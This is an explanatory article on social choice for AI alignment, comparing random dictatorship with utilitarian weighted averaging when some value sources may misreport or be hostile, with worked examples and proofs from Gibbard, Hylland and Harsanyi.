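# Random dictatorship versus utilitarian averaging when some value sources may be adversarial

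## Candidate objectives, value sources and hostile reports

Random dictatorship and utilitarian averaging are rules for making one decision when several parties want different things. Random dictatorship picks one party at random and chooses that party's favorite option. Utilitarian averaging has every party score every option and chooses the option with the highest total. Both rules come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective choice. Researchers now apply that theory to AI systems, which often act for people who disagree about what the system should do.

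Such disagreement is common. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* mentions annotators who differ over which of two chatbot answers is better, and an AI assistant that has to plan one vacation for a whole family. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested their methods on people's higher-stakes choices about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that a designer could also treat ethical principles as voters that each rank an AI system's outputs.

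A *value source* is a person, group, labeler or moral theory that supplies an objective to be combined with others. A labeler compares a model's answers for use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers people prefer. A *candidate objective* is one source's scoring of the options.

A system never directly observes what a source values. It receives a *report*, the objective that the source states, which may differ from the source's true objective. A *hostile source* lies to steer the outcome or has a true objective that is harmful to the other sources.

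### The two rules and a running example

Take n sources and a finite list of options, and write rᵢ(x) for the score that source i reports for option x. The *weighted-average rule* gives each source a fixed weight wᵢ, with no weight negative and all of them summing to 1, and picks the option x with the largest value of

w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x).

When the weights are equal, dividing by n doesn't change which option wins, so the scores can simply be summed. With scores between 0 and 1, this is range voting, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use as their benchmark for total welfare, the sum of all the sources' true scores. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes the same arithmetic, a weighted average, as a common way to merge several rewards into one when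 training language models. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the rule a philosophical foundation by deriving weighted sums from axioms about rational choice.

*Random dictatorship*, or the random draw, gives each source a fixed probability pᵢ, draws one source using those probabilities, and picks that source's favorite option. An option's chance of winning is therefore the total probability of the sources that rank it first. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes the procedure as drawing a ballot from a hat and choosing the option ranked first on it. If a source has several favorites, the procedure needs a tie-breaking rule. The usual one, which Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, calls random serial dictatorship, puts all the sources in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining options to those it likes best.

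The random draw uses only the top choice in a report. The weighted-average rule uses the whole report, including how narrowly a second choice missed being first. This gives the rule more information, but it also lets a liar falsify more.

In an invented example with ten value sources, a food charity's dispatch software must follow one of four policies. Policy A favors the nearest pantries, B favors the neediest ones, C blends A and B, and H diverts the food to a reseller.

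| | A | B | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest sources, each | 1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Four honest sources, each | 0.3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| One hostile source, true values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total over the nine honest sources | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.65 | 0 |

Policy A's total, for instance, is 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.2. None of the ten sources puts C first, but all nine honest ones score it close to their favorite. If the hostile source reports its true values, which it may not, H's total rises from 0 to 1 and the other totals don't change.

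### Lotteries, scales and standards for a rule

A *lottery* assigns a probability to each option, such as 0.5 to A and 0.5 to C. A source's *expected utility* from a lottery is the sum of its scores for the options, each multiplied by that option's probability. For one of the five sources that favor A, this lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. Expected utility cannot be calculated from rankings alone, because two sources may both rank A over C and C over B but disagree about whether getting C for certain is better than a coin flip between A and B.

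Scores bring a difficulty of their own, because they have no natural unit. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider several people whose reward functions a system must combine. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's own best policy unchanged, but it can change the policy that maximizes the sum. Watching the person act does not settle which scale is right, since both versions predict the same behavior. *Normalization* is the standard repair: it rescales each report so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, by the formula

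(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Normalization turns reports of 20, 50 and 80 into 0, 0.5 and 1. All the scores in the table are already on this scale. Normalization stops a source from gaining influence by reporting a score of a million, but it also gives a source that hardly cares about the outcome the same range as one with far more at stake. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede that the choice is arguably ad hoc, but defend it as the most natural instruction for voters who must score candidates from 0 to 1.

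A rule is *strategyproof* if no source can ever raise its own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule that picks an option without reading any reports is strategyproof, because lying can't change the outcome. Brandt points out that a rule can fail this standard because a source would gain by lying under some contrived and very unlikely set of utilities. Knowing that a rule is manipulable is therefore little help in judging how often sources gain by lying or how much damage their lies do.

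*Unanimity* requires the rule to choose an option with certainty if every source ranks it first, which excludes blind picking. If ten sources all put A first, the rule must choose A.

Efficiency has a weaker and a stronger form. A rule is *ex post efficient* if it gives zero probability to any option that every source ranks below the same alternative. This is weak protection against malice, because a single dissenting source can make such an option permissible. All nine honest sources rank H last, but the hostile source ranks it first, so an ex post efficient rule may still choose it. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof and ex post efficient rules that use only rankings.

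A rule is *ex ante efficient* if it never yields a lottery when another lottery would give every source higher expected utility. Suppose one friend scores the opera 1 and football 0, another scores them the opposite way, and both score a film 0.8. A coin flip between opera and football gives each friend an expected utility of 0.5, while the film gives each 0.8. The coin flip is therefore not ex ante efficient, but it is ex post efficient because neither the opera nor football is worse than the film for both friends.

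Economists and computer scientists measure how much a rule loses by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable result and what the rule achieves. If the best option has total welfare of 8 and a rule yields 4 on average, the ratio is 2. The distortion is the highest such ratio that any set of sources can produce. Some authors, such as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, invert the ratio, so that 1 is perfect and lower is worse.

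With only two options and equal weights, honesty and welfare do not conflict. Every normalized report gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the option with more supporters also has the higher total, and a source that votes against its favorite can only hurt itself. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that majority vote is therefore both strategyproof and welfare-maximizing. The choice between rules becomes hard with three or more options. In Brandt's two-option example, two people prefer *a* and one prefers *b*. Majority vote satisfies two thirds of them, while random dictatorship satisfies each person with an average probability of 5/9, though it does leave the person in the minority some chance.

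### What the draw draws, and what the average averages

Random dictatorship can draw over sources or over distinct objectives. The table has ten sources but only three different sets of scores. Drawing over sources with equal probabilities gives the hostile one a 1/10 chance of being picked. Drawing over distinct objectives instead raises that chance to 1/3, the same as for the objective that five sources share.

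Drawing from the distinct objectives also rewards lying. Suppose one of the five sources that favor A reports 0.84 for C instead of 0.85. There are now four distinct objectives, two of them with A on top, so A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2. That source's expected utility rises from about 0.43 to 0.575. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because the designer fixes the probabilities before any report arrives. Wojtowicz and colleagues state explicitly that truthful reporting is safe even for people who do not know the probabilities, provided that the probabilities do not depend on what people report.

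Averaging scores is also easily confused with averaging the settings that the sources would choose. The weighted-average rule averages scores, then picks the option with the highest average. Suppose a self-driving car is approaching an obstacle, and one passenger wants to pass it on the left and the other on the right. The average of their preferred steering angles points straight at the obstacle. The weighted-average rule would never pick that course, since both passengers score it 0.

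The random draw is closer to an average of settings. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize everything an AI system does across its queries in one vector, its *impact*, defined so that each person's welfare is a linear function of it. The weighted-average rule averages people's preferences and then finds the best impact for that average preference. The random draw instead starts from each person's ideal impact, and its expected result is the average of those ideals. Only the expected result is an average, since the car would still go left half the time and right half the time.

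They also show that drawing one person once and following that person throughout has the same expected impact as drawing afresh for every query, but the risks differ greatly. In the running example, a single draw gives the hostile source a one in ten chance of deciding everything, and otherwise it decides nothing. Fresh draws give it about a tenth of the decisions, and after fifty draws the chance that it has decided at least one exceeds 99 percent. Which is worse depends on how much harm a single bad decision can do.

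### Three threats

The simplest threat is a source that misreports out of self-interest, without necessarily being malicious. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a user who thinks a product deserves a 7, sees an average of 6, and enters a 10 to offset the other ratings. Conitzer and colleagues apply the idea to people who rate chatbot answers. If one evaluator honestly gives a 3 and two others give a 6, the average is 5. By entering 0 instead, the first evaluator lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they think is right. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who finds the average too high or too low, and can move it, has a reason to understate or overstate.

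In these examples the average is itself the outcome. Under the weighted-average rule, a source has the same incentive to misreport and can act on it by underrating a rival, as when a source that favors A reports 0 for C. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that labelers may manipulate the process to bring a model closer to their own beliefs and goals. When the source is a moral theory, whoever writes down its scores may have similar motives.

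Strategyproofness removes the reason to lie, but it doesn't protect against a source whose true values are harmful. The tenth source in the table can do its worst while telling the truth, by reporting 1 for H and 0 for everything else. Any protection against such a source has to come from other measures, such as limits on the options or on who counts as a source.

An adversary can add fake or duplicated sources. Conitzer and Yokoo call this tactic false-name manipulation and relate it to the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one attacker operates under many identities. Their example is a majority vote between two options, which is otherwise well behaved. One person prefers A and two prefer B, but the first person registers two extra identities, and A wins by three votes to two. All three votes for A express a sincere preference, so a test for false preferences would not detect the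 manipulation. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) therefore treats immunity to multiple votes as a separate property, meant for settings where voters' identities are hard to verify.

Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reports that the UK Department of Health and Social Care classified 77 percent of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping as bot-generated. Almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) puts the share at 76 percent. The department excluded the bot responses from its analysis. If it had instead picked one response at random from the full set, it would have had about a three in four chance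 of picking one from a bot.

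## The case for drawing one source at random

Drawing one source at random gives real sources no reason to misreport what they value, though it offers no protection against a flood of fake ones. When there are three or more options and the sources may have any preferences over them, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity. Under every other rule, either some source could gain by lying in some situation, or an option that all the sources put first might lose.

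The random draw is strategyproof because a report matters only if the draw lands on the source that made it, and the rule then picks the option at the top of that report. A source that lists anything but its true favorite first will, if drawn, get something it likes less. It also can't raise its chance of being drawn, because the designer fixed the probabilities in advance. The source needs no information about the other reports to choose its best report, and the designer doesn't have to guess how sources might lie.

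Proving that no other rule has both properties is the hard part. Gibbard did it in 1977 for rules that use rankings, and the economist Aanund Hylland did it in 1980 for rules that use scores.

The result depends on randomness. In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had separately proved that any rule that picks a single winner from rankings without randomness can be manipulated, unless one fixed source always gets its way or only two options can ever win. A designer who wanted such a rule to be strategyproof with three options that could each win would have to put one source permanently in charge, and that source would decide every outcome even if it turned out to be hostile.

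### Gibbard's theorem on rankings

Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers every rule that takes a ranking without ties from each source and assigns a probability to each option. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a probability mixture of *unilateral* and *duple* rules, which means that it selects one of these rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and uses that rule to decide. A unilateral rule depends on only one source's ballot. A duple rule can only choose between two options, which the designer fixes before seeing any ballots.

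Gibbard gives three examples of strategyproof rules and calls all of them unattractive. The first is the random draw, a mixture of unilateral rules. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. This pair vote is strategyproof because a ballot only affects the choice between the two options drawn, and a source that reverses its true preference between them can only help the one it likes less. The third flips a coin to choose between the random draw and the pair vote.

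The pair vote does surprisingly well in the food-charity example. Suppose the hostile source ranks H first, then A, C and B. Policy A then beats each of the others, C beats B and H, and B beats only H. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely, so A wins with probability 1/2, C with 1/3 and B with 1/6. H never wins, whereas the random draw picks it one time in ten. The pair vote's weakness is that even if all ten sources ranked A first, A would be in only three of the six pairs, so some other policy would win half the time.

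Not every mixture of unilateral and duple rules is strategyproof, since a unilateral rule could pick the option a source ranks last. The full theorem therefore also restricts how each component responds when a source swaps two neighboring options on its ballot. Only the probabilities of those two options may change, and the one that moves up must not become less likely.

If a rule is strategyproof, a source that ranks A, C, B and H in that order cannot change A's probability by swapping C and B. If the swap raised A's probability, a source with that ranking that cared about almost nothing but A would make the swap dishonestly. If the swap lowered A's probability, a source that cared just as much about A but truly ranked B above C would gain by reporting C above B. Gibbard's proof separates out the part of the rule that each source controls alone, then shows that the rest consists of contests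 between pairs of options.

The economist Hugo Sonnenschein noticed that if such a rule must also be ex post efficient, and there are at least three options, the mixture cannot include a duple rule. If every source prefers some third option to both members of the fixed pair, efficiency requires both members to have zero probability, but the duple rule has to choose one of them.

The unilateral rules that remain must always choose their source's favorite. Suppose one sometimes chose B when its source ranked A higher. The rule ignores the other ballots, so it would still choose B if all the other sources also ranked A above B. Every source would then prefer A to B, so choosing B would violate efficiency. Each component of the mixture is therefore a dictatorship, and the whole rule is a random dictatorship.

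Unanimity alone is enough to reach the same conclusion. If all the sources rank A first, A must win for certain, so every component of the mixture must choose A. A duple rule can't choose A when A is outside its pair. A unilateral rule must choose A whenever its own source ranks A first, because it uses only that source's ranking and so gives the same result as it would under full agreement.

### Hylland's theorem on scores

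A ranking doesn't show how much a source prefers one option to another, so a rule that uses scores might seem able to do better. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, explain why this possibility was difficult to exclude. When a strategyproof rule uses rankings, swapping two adjacent options in a source's ranking can change only the probabilities of those two options. When a rule uses scores, changing one option's score could in principle change every option's probability.

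Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that, with at least three options, a rule that uses scores is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Such a rule can take every score as input, but its outcome depends only on the sources' top choices.

With normalized reports, the weighted-average rule satisfies unanimity, because an option that every source puts first has the highest possible total. The rule isn't a random dictatorship, because it can choose an option that is nobody's favorite. The theorem therefore implies that a source can sometimes gain by lying.

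Under utilitarian averaging, a source can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its scores. Suppose Source 1 scores the opera 1, a film 0.8 and football 0, while Source 2 scores football 1, the film 0.8 and the opera 0.5. With equal weights, the film wins with a total of 1.6, against 1.5 for the opera and 1 for football. If Source 1 instead reports 0.5 for the film, the film's total drops to 1.3 and the opera wins.

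A rule that responds to how strongly sources prefer an option gives them a reason to misreport that strength, even if the rule uses their scores cautiously. Suppose a rule starts with an even draw between the opera and football, then shifts probability equally from both to the film, shifting more the higher the sources score the film. Source 1 values the opera at 1 and football at 0, so the probability shifted away from them was worth an average of 0.5 to it. If it values the film above 0.5, it benefits from shifting as much as possible and should exaggerate its score. If it values the film below 0.5, it should report 0.

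The designer could make the rule depend only on whether each source scores the film above or below 0.5. That removes the reason to exaggerate, but a source with two nearly equal favorites can then gain by misreporting which one it prefers. Such near ties are the main tool in the proof by Dutta and colleagues. The proof for two sources has five claims. Suppose a rule is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity, Source 1's favorite is the opera, and Source 2's is football.

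In Claim 1, Source 2 scores the opera only just below football. If it falsely reported the opera as its favorite, unanimity would guarantee the opera, which it scores at almost 1. Honest reporting must give it at least as high an expected score. As the gap between football and the opera shrinks to zero, their combined probability must therefore approach 1, and the film's probability must approach 0.

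Under Claim 2, as long as Source 1 gives the opera its highest score, the rest of its report does not affect how this probability splits between the opera and football. If certain lower scores gave the opera a larger share, Source 1 would report them whether or not they were true, because it prefers the opera to football.

Claim 3 is that the opera's share is the same whichever of the two sources has the near tie. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) published an erratum under the same title after John Hegeman of Stanford University pointed out that they had exchanged the order of two limits without justification in their original argument for this claim.

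They could repair half of the claim. The opera's share cannot be larger when Source 1 has a near tie than when it cares only about the opera, because a Source 1 that cared only about the opera would then fake a near tie. The other half needed an extra assumption, such as that an option every source places last gets zero probability, and they could not show that the assumption was unnecessary. Ex post efficient rules already meet this assumption when every source ranks the option strictly last, so the two-source argument works for those rules.

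Hylland's own proof of the theorem differs from this one, and Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, gives another that also covers ties. Nandeibam first shows that every group of sources has a fixed amount of power, and that the combined power of separate groups is the sum of their individual powers.

Claim 4 says that the split is the same for every pair of favorites. Suppose Source 1 could secure a larger share for the opera against football than for the film against football. A Source 1 that liked the film best and the opera almost as much would then falsely name the opera as its favorite. To prevent this, Source 1's share must be the same number, λ, whatever the two favorites are, which leaves 1 − λ for Source 2. These shares look like the probabilities of drawing each source, but so far they hold only for near ties.

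The last step, Claim 5, is that an option that is neither source's favorite has no chance of winning. Under a strategyproof rule, raising a source's score for the film cannot make the film less likely to win. So if the film ever has a chance of winning when it is neither source's favorite, it still has one when both sources score it just below their favorites.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and in this situation the rule gives 0.4 to the opera, 0.4 to football and 0.2 to the film. Suppose also that Source 1 actually likes the film best, with the opera almost level and football at 0. If it reports honestly, it gets the film with probability 0.5. It gains by pretending to like the opera slightly more, because it then gets the opera or the film with probability 0.6, and it values both at nearly 1.

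Changing the numbers does not avoid the problem. To keep Source 1 honest, the probability of everything except football must be at most λ. To keep Source 2 honest, the probability of everything except the opera must be at most 1 − λ. The sum of these two probabilities counts the film twice and the other options once, so 1 plus the film's probability must be at most 1, which means the film's probability must be zero.

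To handle more sources, Dutta and colleagues merge two of them into one and build up from smaller groups to larger ones. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the random-dictatorship result to rules that select a set of options instead of just one.

### Why the drawing probabilities must stay fixed

Hylland's theorem allows the designer to choose any drawing probabilities that do not depend on the reports. The designer can therefore give a distrusted source a small probability, or zero.

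One reason appears in the last step of the proof by Dutta and colleagues. Suppose a change in Source 3's report moved drawing probability from Source 2 to Source 1. If Source 3 shared Source 1's favorite and considered Source 2's favorite the worst option, it would submit whichever report gave Source 1 the higher chance, even if its own chance of being drawn stayed the same.

A source could also try to increase its own chance of being drawn. Suppose the charity's designer doubles the drawing weight of any source that scores everything but its favorite below 0.5, to give more say to sources with strong feelings. If every source reports truthfully, only the hostile one qualifies, and H's probability rises from 1/10 to 2/11. A source that favors B then has an expected utility of 0.5. By reporting 0.4 for C instead of 0.85, it doubles its own weight and raises its expected utility to about 0.54.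 If all nine non-hostile sources do the same, every source is again equally likely to be drawn, and the reported scores for C are no longer informative.

A designer can still use information from elsewhere, such as proof of identity or a professional qualification. A track record is riskier if it includes earlier reports to the same system, since a source might then distort its current report to gain influence later.

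### Two readings of the result

Gibbard regarded his theorem as bad news because it meant that a community could have strategyproofness only by using a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, and he considered any such mixture "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions." He also proved that requiring ex ante efficiency leaves only a fixed dictatorship, and Brandt (2026) states the matching result for scores in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*.

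Dutta and colleagues illustrate the complaint with an example in which a thousand voters choose among 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favorite, but all share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never selects that second choice, only one voter's favorite, which every other voter may consider hardly better than the worst option.

Others found the theorem more encouraging. In 1979 the economist Salvador Barberà thought there were enough strategyproof rules to include some reasonable ones. Brandt, who cites Barberà, calls the theorem "much more positive" than the earlier one about rules without chance. An equal random draw treats all the sources alike, whereas a fixed dictatorship gives all power to one. Economists already use the random draw and related methods to assign objects fairly among people.

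Barberà also showed that a rule based on Borda scores is strategyproof. With four options, a source's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and its last none, and each option wins with probability proportional to its total points. In the charity example, where the hostile source again ranks H first, then A, C and B, A gets 21 of the 60 points, C 19, B 17 and H 3. The compromise C wins almost a third of the time instead of never, and H's chance falls from 10 to 5 percent.

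But this rule violates unanimity too. If every source ranked A first, A would win only half the time. Barberà's more attractive rules lie outside the class that unanimity permits, so Gibbard's complaint about that class still stands. A designer who is mainly worried about a hostile source's favorite may still choose one of them, accepting some needless randomness to reduce the chance of disaster. A designer who insists that a unanimous favorite must always win can choose only the probability of drawing each source.

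The disagreement also arises because Gibbard compared the random draw with a good collective decision by honest people, while Brandt compared it with a permanent dictator. When some sources may be hostile, a designer cannot count on an honest decision, so Gibbard's comparison is less decisive. The thousand-voter example still counts against the random draw, because the draw performs badly there even if everyone tells the truth.

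### Where the theorems stop

The argument for Hylland's theorem depends on near ties. Dutta and colleagues showed that the theorem fails if any two options a source values differently must differ by at least some amount η. For two sources and three options, they construct a rule that gives a shared second choice some probability if both sources score it at least 0.5. This probability can be as high as η/(1 + η), which is 20 percent if η is 0.25, about 9 percent if η is 0.1, and about 1 percent if η is 0.01.

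The limit exists because a source could otherwise gain by misreporting its favorite. Suppose η is 0.25 and Source 1 scores the film 1, the opera 0.75 and football 0. Source 2 prefers football, then the film, then the opera, and scores the film at least 0.5. Both prefer the film to the opera, so the rule splits the probability evenly between the film and football, which gives Source 1 an expected utility of 0.5. If Source 1 falsely ranks the opera just above the film, the film becomes a shared second choice. Suppose the rule then gives the film 20 percent and the opera and football 40 percent each. Football is now less likely, but the opera often replaces the film, so Source 1's expected utility is still 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. If the rule gave a shared second choice more than 20 percent, Source 1 would gain by lying. When η is smaller, the opera can be a closer substitute for the film,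 so the limit is lower.

A designer cannot create the exception by handing out rating forms with only five levels, because it depends on what sources truly value. A source whose two best options differ by less than one level could still gain by reversing them. Dutta and colleagues also prove that, as η approaches zero, any convergent sequence of strategyproof and unanimous rules approaches a random dictatorship. They could not determine how much probability a shared second choice can get in general, and they suspect that few such rules exist with four or more options.

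*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) describes a result that counts against a related objection, that strategyproofness guards against sources with improbable values. The economist Arunava Sen showed that three types of source are enough for strategyproofness to force random dictatorship among ex post efficient rules. One type has an arbitrarily large gap between its first and second choices, another between its second and third, and another between its third and fourth. The 2025 paper finds that the last type is unnecessary.

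It also measures how much a rule can improve on the random draw when near ties are possible. If nine of ten sources agree on a favorite, an equal random draw picks it with probability 0.9. Suppose the gap between each source's first and second choices is at most 2.5 percent of the gap between its second and third. Then no ex post efficient rule that is strategyproof for such sources can guarantee the shared favorite a probability of 0.95. The honest sources in the charity example have much clearer favorites, with a first gap of 0.15 and a second of 0.55. At that ratio, the bound does not rule out any guarantee when at least half of the sources agree. The case for the random draw is therefore weaker when a designer has good reason to believe that sources rarely have near ties between their top two choices.

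The theorems also assume that a source may rank the options in any order, an assumption known as the full domain. *Restricted probabilistic fixed ballot rules and hybrid domains* contrasts this domain with single-peaked preferences, under which the options lie along a line and each source likes them less the farther they are from its ideal. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch also say that Gibbard's conclusion relies on the full domain in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*.

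The proofs fail under the restriction because they rely on imagining sources with particular preferences. If the charity's policies lay on a line with C between A and B, no source could rank A first and B second, so the near tie between A and B that Claim 1 requires would be impossible. Other strategyproof rules become available, including ones that choose a median.

Gibbard shows that his theorem fails if sources may rank options equally. In his counterexample, a fixed dictator chooses first, and a "prime henchman" breaks any tie among the dictator's favorites. This rule is strategyproof, but it isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, since the henchman's ballot sometimes affects the outcome. The theorem still applies to any set of ballots without ties, and Gibbard thought this was enough to condemn the whole rule.

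With ties, the random draw also loses some of its efficiency. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four sources:

| Source | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Random serial dictatorship, the usual way to extend the random draw to rankings with ties, gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each and c and d 1/12 each. Option c wins if Source 1 comes first and narrows the options to a and c, and Source 4 comes next and prefers c to a. Option d wins in the same way if Source 2 comes first and Source 3 next. Yet all four sources would be better off with an even chance of a or b, whatever scores lie behind their rankings.

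Brandl and colleagues prove that no tie-breaking method can fix this. With at least four sources and four options, no rule that matches the random draw when favorites are unique can be efficient and strategyproof while treating all sources alike and all options alike. This holds even if a lie counts as successful only when it helps the source whatever its exact scores. Ties therefore weaken the random draw, but Brandt reports a later theorem that no rule can meet the other conditions, even if it doesn't have to match the random draw. Researchers found this theorem with a computer's help and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle.

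Without unanimity, much less is known about rules that use scores. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà identify a large class of strategyproof ones, but nobody has a full description comparable to Gibbard's theorem for rankings. Such rules can take into account how strongly a source prefers one option to another. For example, a rule could offer one source a fixed choice between C for certain and a coin flip between A and B, and select whichever has the higher expected utility according to that source's scores. The source has no reason to lie, because its report only selects from a menu that it can't change. But this rule can't choose A for certain, even if A is everyone's favorite.

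### Coalitions can gain together

Strategyproofness prevents a source from gaining by misreporting alone, but several sources can still gain by agreeing to misreport. The two friends who disagree about the opera and football both score a film 0.8. If both name the film as their favorite, it wins for certain, and each gets 0.8 instead of the 0.5 they can expect from truthful reports under an equal random draw. If only one names it, that friend's expected utility falls to 0.4.

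The same deal can work when the friends have unequal chances in the draw. If one friend has a 70 percent chance, that friend gains when their score for the film is above 0.7, and the other gains when theirs is above 0.3. Gibbard uses this construction to prove his corollary on ex ante efficiency.

Barberà studied manipulation by groups in another 1979 paper. According to Brandt's survey, the random draw still gives limited protection against it when sources have strict rankings. No group can find a misreport that benefits all its members under every set of scores consistent with their rankings. The film deal depends on those scores, and if both sources valued the film at 0.3, the deal would leave them worse off.

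In the charity example, all nine honest sources could agree to name C. Those that favor A would see their expected utility rise from 0.62 to 0.765, and those that favor B from 0.55 to 0.765. The hostile source would keep its 10 percent chance of getting H. This coalition hurts nobody, but other coalitions can hurt people outside them. Suppose a third friend joins the two choosing between the opera, football and the film, and each friend has an equal chance of being drawn. The newcomer scores a concert 1, the opera and football 0.6 each, and the film 0. The other two score the concert 0. If they agree to name the film, each raises their own expected utility from about 0.33 to 0.53, while the newcomer's falls from about 0.73 to 0.33. The coalition can redirect only the two-thirds probability that its members already hold, so the newcomer keeps a one-third chance of getting the concert.

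Such agreements are also hard to keep. If eight of the nine honest sources name C, a ninth that favors A does better by naming A, with an expected utility of 0.78 instead of 0.765. The members must therefore trust one another or have some way to enforce the agreement. Hostile sources that all want the same thing don't need an agreement, because naming its true favorite is already each source's best strategy.

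## The case for maximizing a weighted average

If the two friends report honestly, the weighted-average rule picks the film without any bargaining, because it counts how much each friend likes their second choice. Finding such compromises is the rule's main practical advantage over the random draw. Harsanyi's theorem gives the rule theoretical support by showing that a group must add up its members' scores if it is to choose consistently between lotteries and respect every preference that all its members share.

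### Compromises that the random draw misses

In the thousand-voter example from Dutta and colleagues, the random draw never selects the second choice that all the voters share. The loss in utility depends on the voters' scores, which the example does not specify. Suppose each voter gives 1 to their own favorite, 0.9 to the shared second choice and 0 to everything else. The second choice then totals 900 and each favorite totals 1, so the weighted-average rule selects the second choice and each voter gets 0.9. Under an equal random draw, each voter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting their favorite, for an expected utility of 0.001. If the voters scored one another's favorites at 0.5 instead of 0, the draw would give each of them about 0.5, and the loss would be much smaller.

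The charity example is less extreme. If only the nine honest sources take part, an equal draw picks A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9. The expected value is 0.689 for each of the five sources that favor A and 0.611 for each of the four that favor B, for an average of 0.654. The weighted-average rule picks C, which gives each of the nine 0.85.

Averaging can leave some sources worse off than the draw would. If all nine scored C at 0.6, A would win with a total of 6.2 against 5.4 for C. The four sources that favor B would then get 0.3 instead of the 0.611 they could expect from the draw. The total would still be higher than the draw's expected 5.89, because a lottery's expected total is an average of its options' totals and cannot exceed the highest.

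The weighted-average rule is ex ante efficient when sources report honestly. If some lottery gave every source a higher expected value than the winning option does, the lottery's expected weighted average would also be higher. At least one option in the lottery would then have a higher weighted average than the winner, which is impossible because the rule picks the option with the highest weighted average.

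### Harsanyi's theorem

In Harsanyi's theorem, a source's scores represent its preferences between lotteries. For example, a source that scores A at 1, H at 0 and C at 0.85 is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with an 85 percent chance of A and a 15 percent chance of H.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present a version of the theorem with three premises:

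- Each source ranks lotteries in line with expected-utility theory.
- The group's own ranking of lotteries, which the system acts on, is also in line with that theory.
- If every source considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too. If some source also strictly prefers it, so does the group. This is the *Pareto condition*.

A ranking of lotteries fits expected-utility theory if it satisfies four axioms. It compares every pair of lotteries (completeness), and if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z (transitivity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which is better (independence). If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse (continuity).

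These premises imply that the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the sources' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk demonstrate this with an example in which Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each scores a banana 1 and a coconut 0. Ann scores an apple *a*, and Bob scores a strawberry *s*. On the group's scale, a banana for each of them is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0. The unknown is *x*, the group's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

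Compare two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Flip 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Under both flips, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to prefer one flip to the other, so by the Pareto condition the group must be indifferent too.

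Flip 1 is worth *x*/2 to the group. To value Flip 2, let *w* be the group's score for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann considers an apple as good as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut. Bob gets a coconut either way, so the group must score an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob at *wa*. In the same way, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth *vs*, where *v* is the group's score for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. Flip 2 is therefore worth (*wa* + *vs*)/2. The flips are equally good, so

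*x* = *wa* + *vs*.

Other formulas fail this test. For example, a group that multiplied Ann's and Bob's scores would value Flip 1 at *as*/2 and Flip 2 at 0, so it would strongly prefer Flip 1 even though neither Ann nor Bob does.

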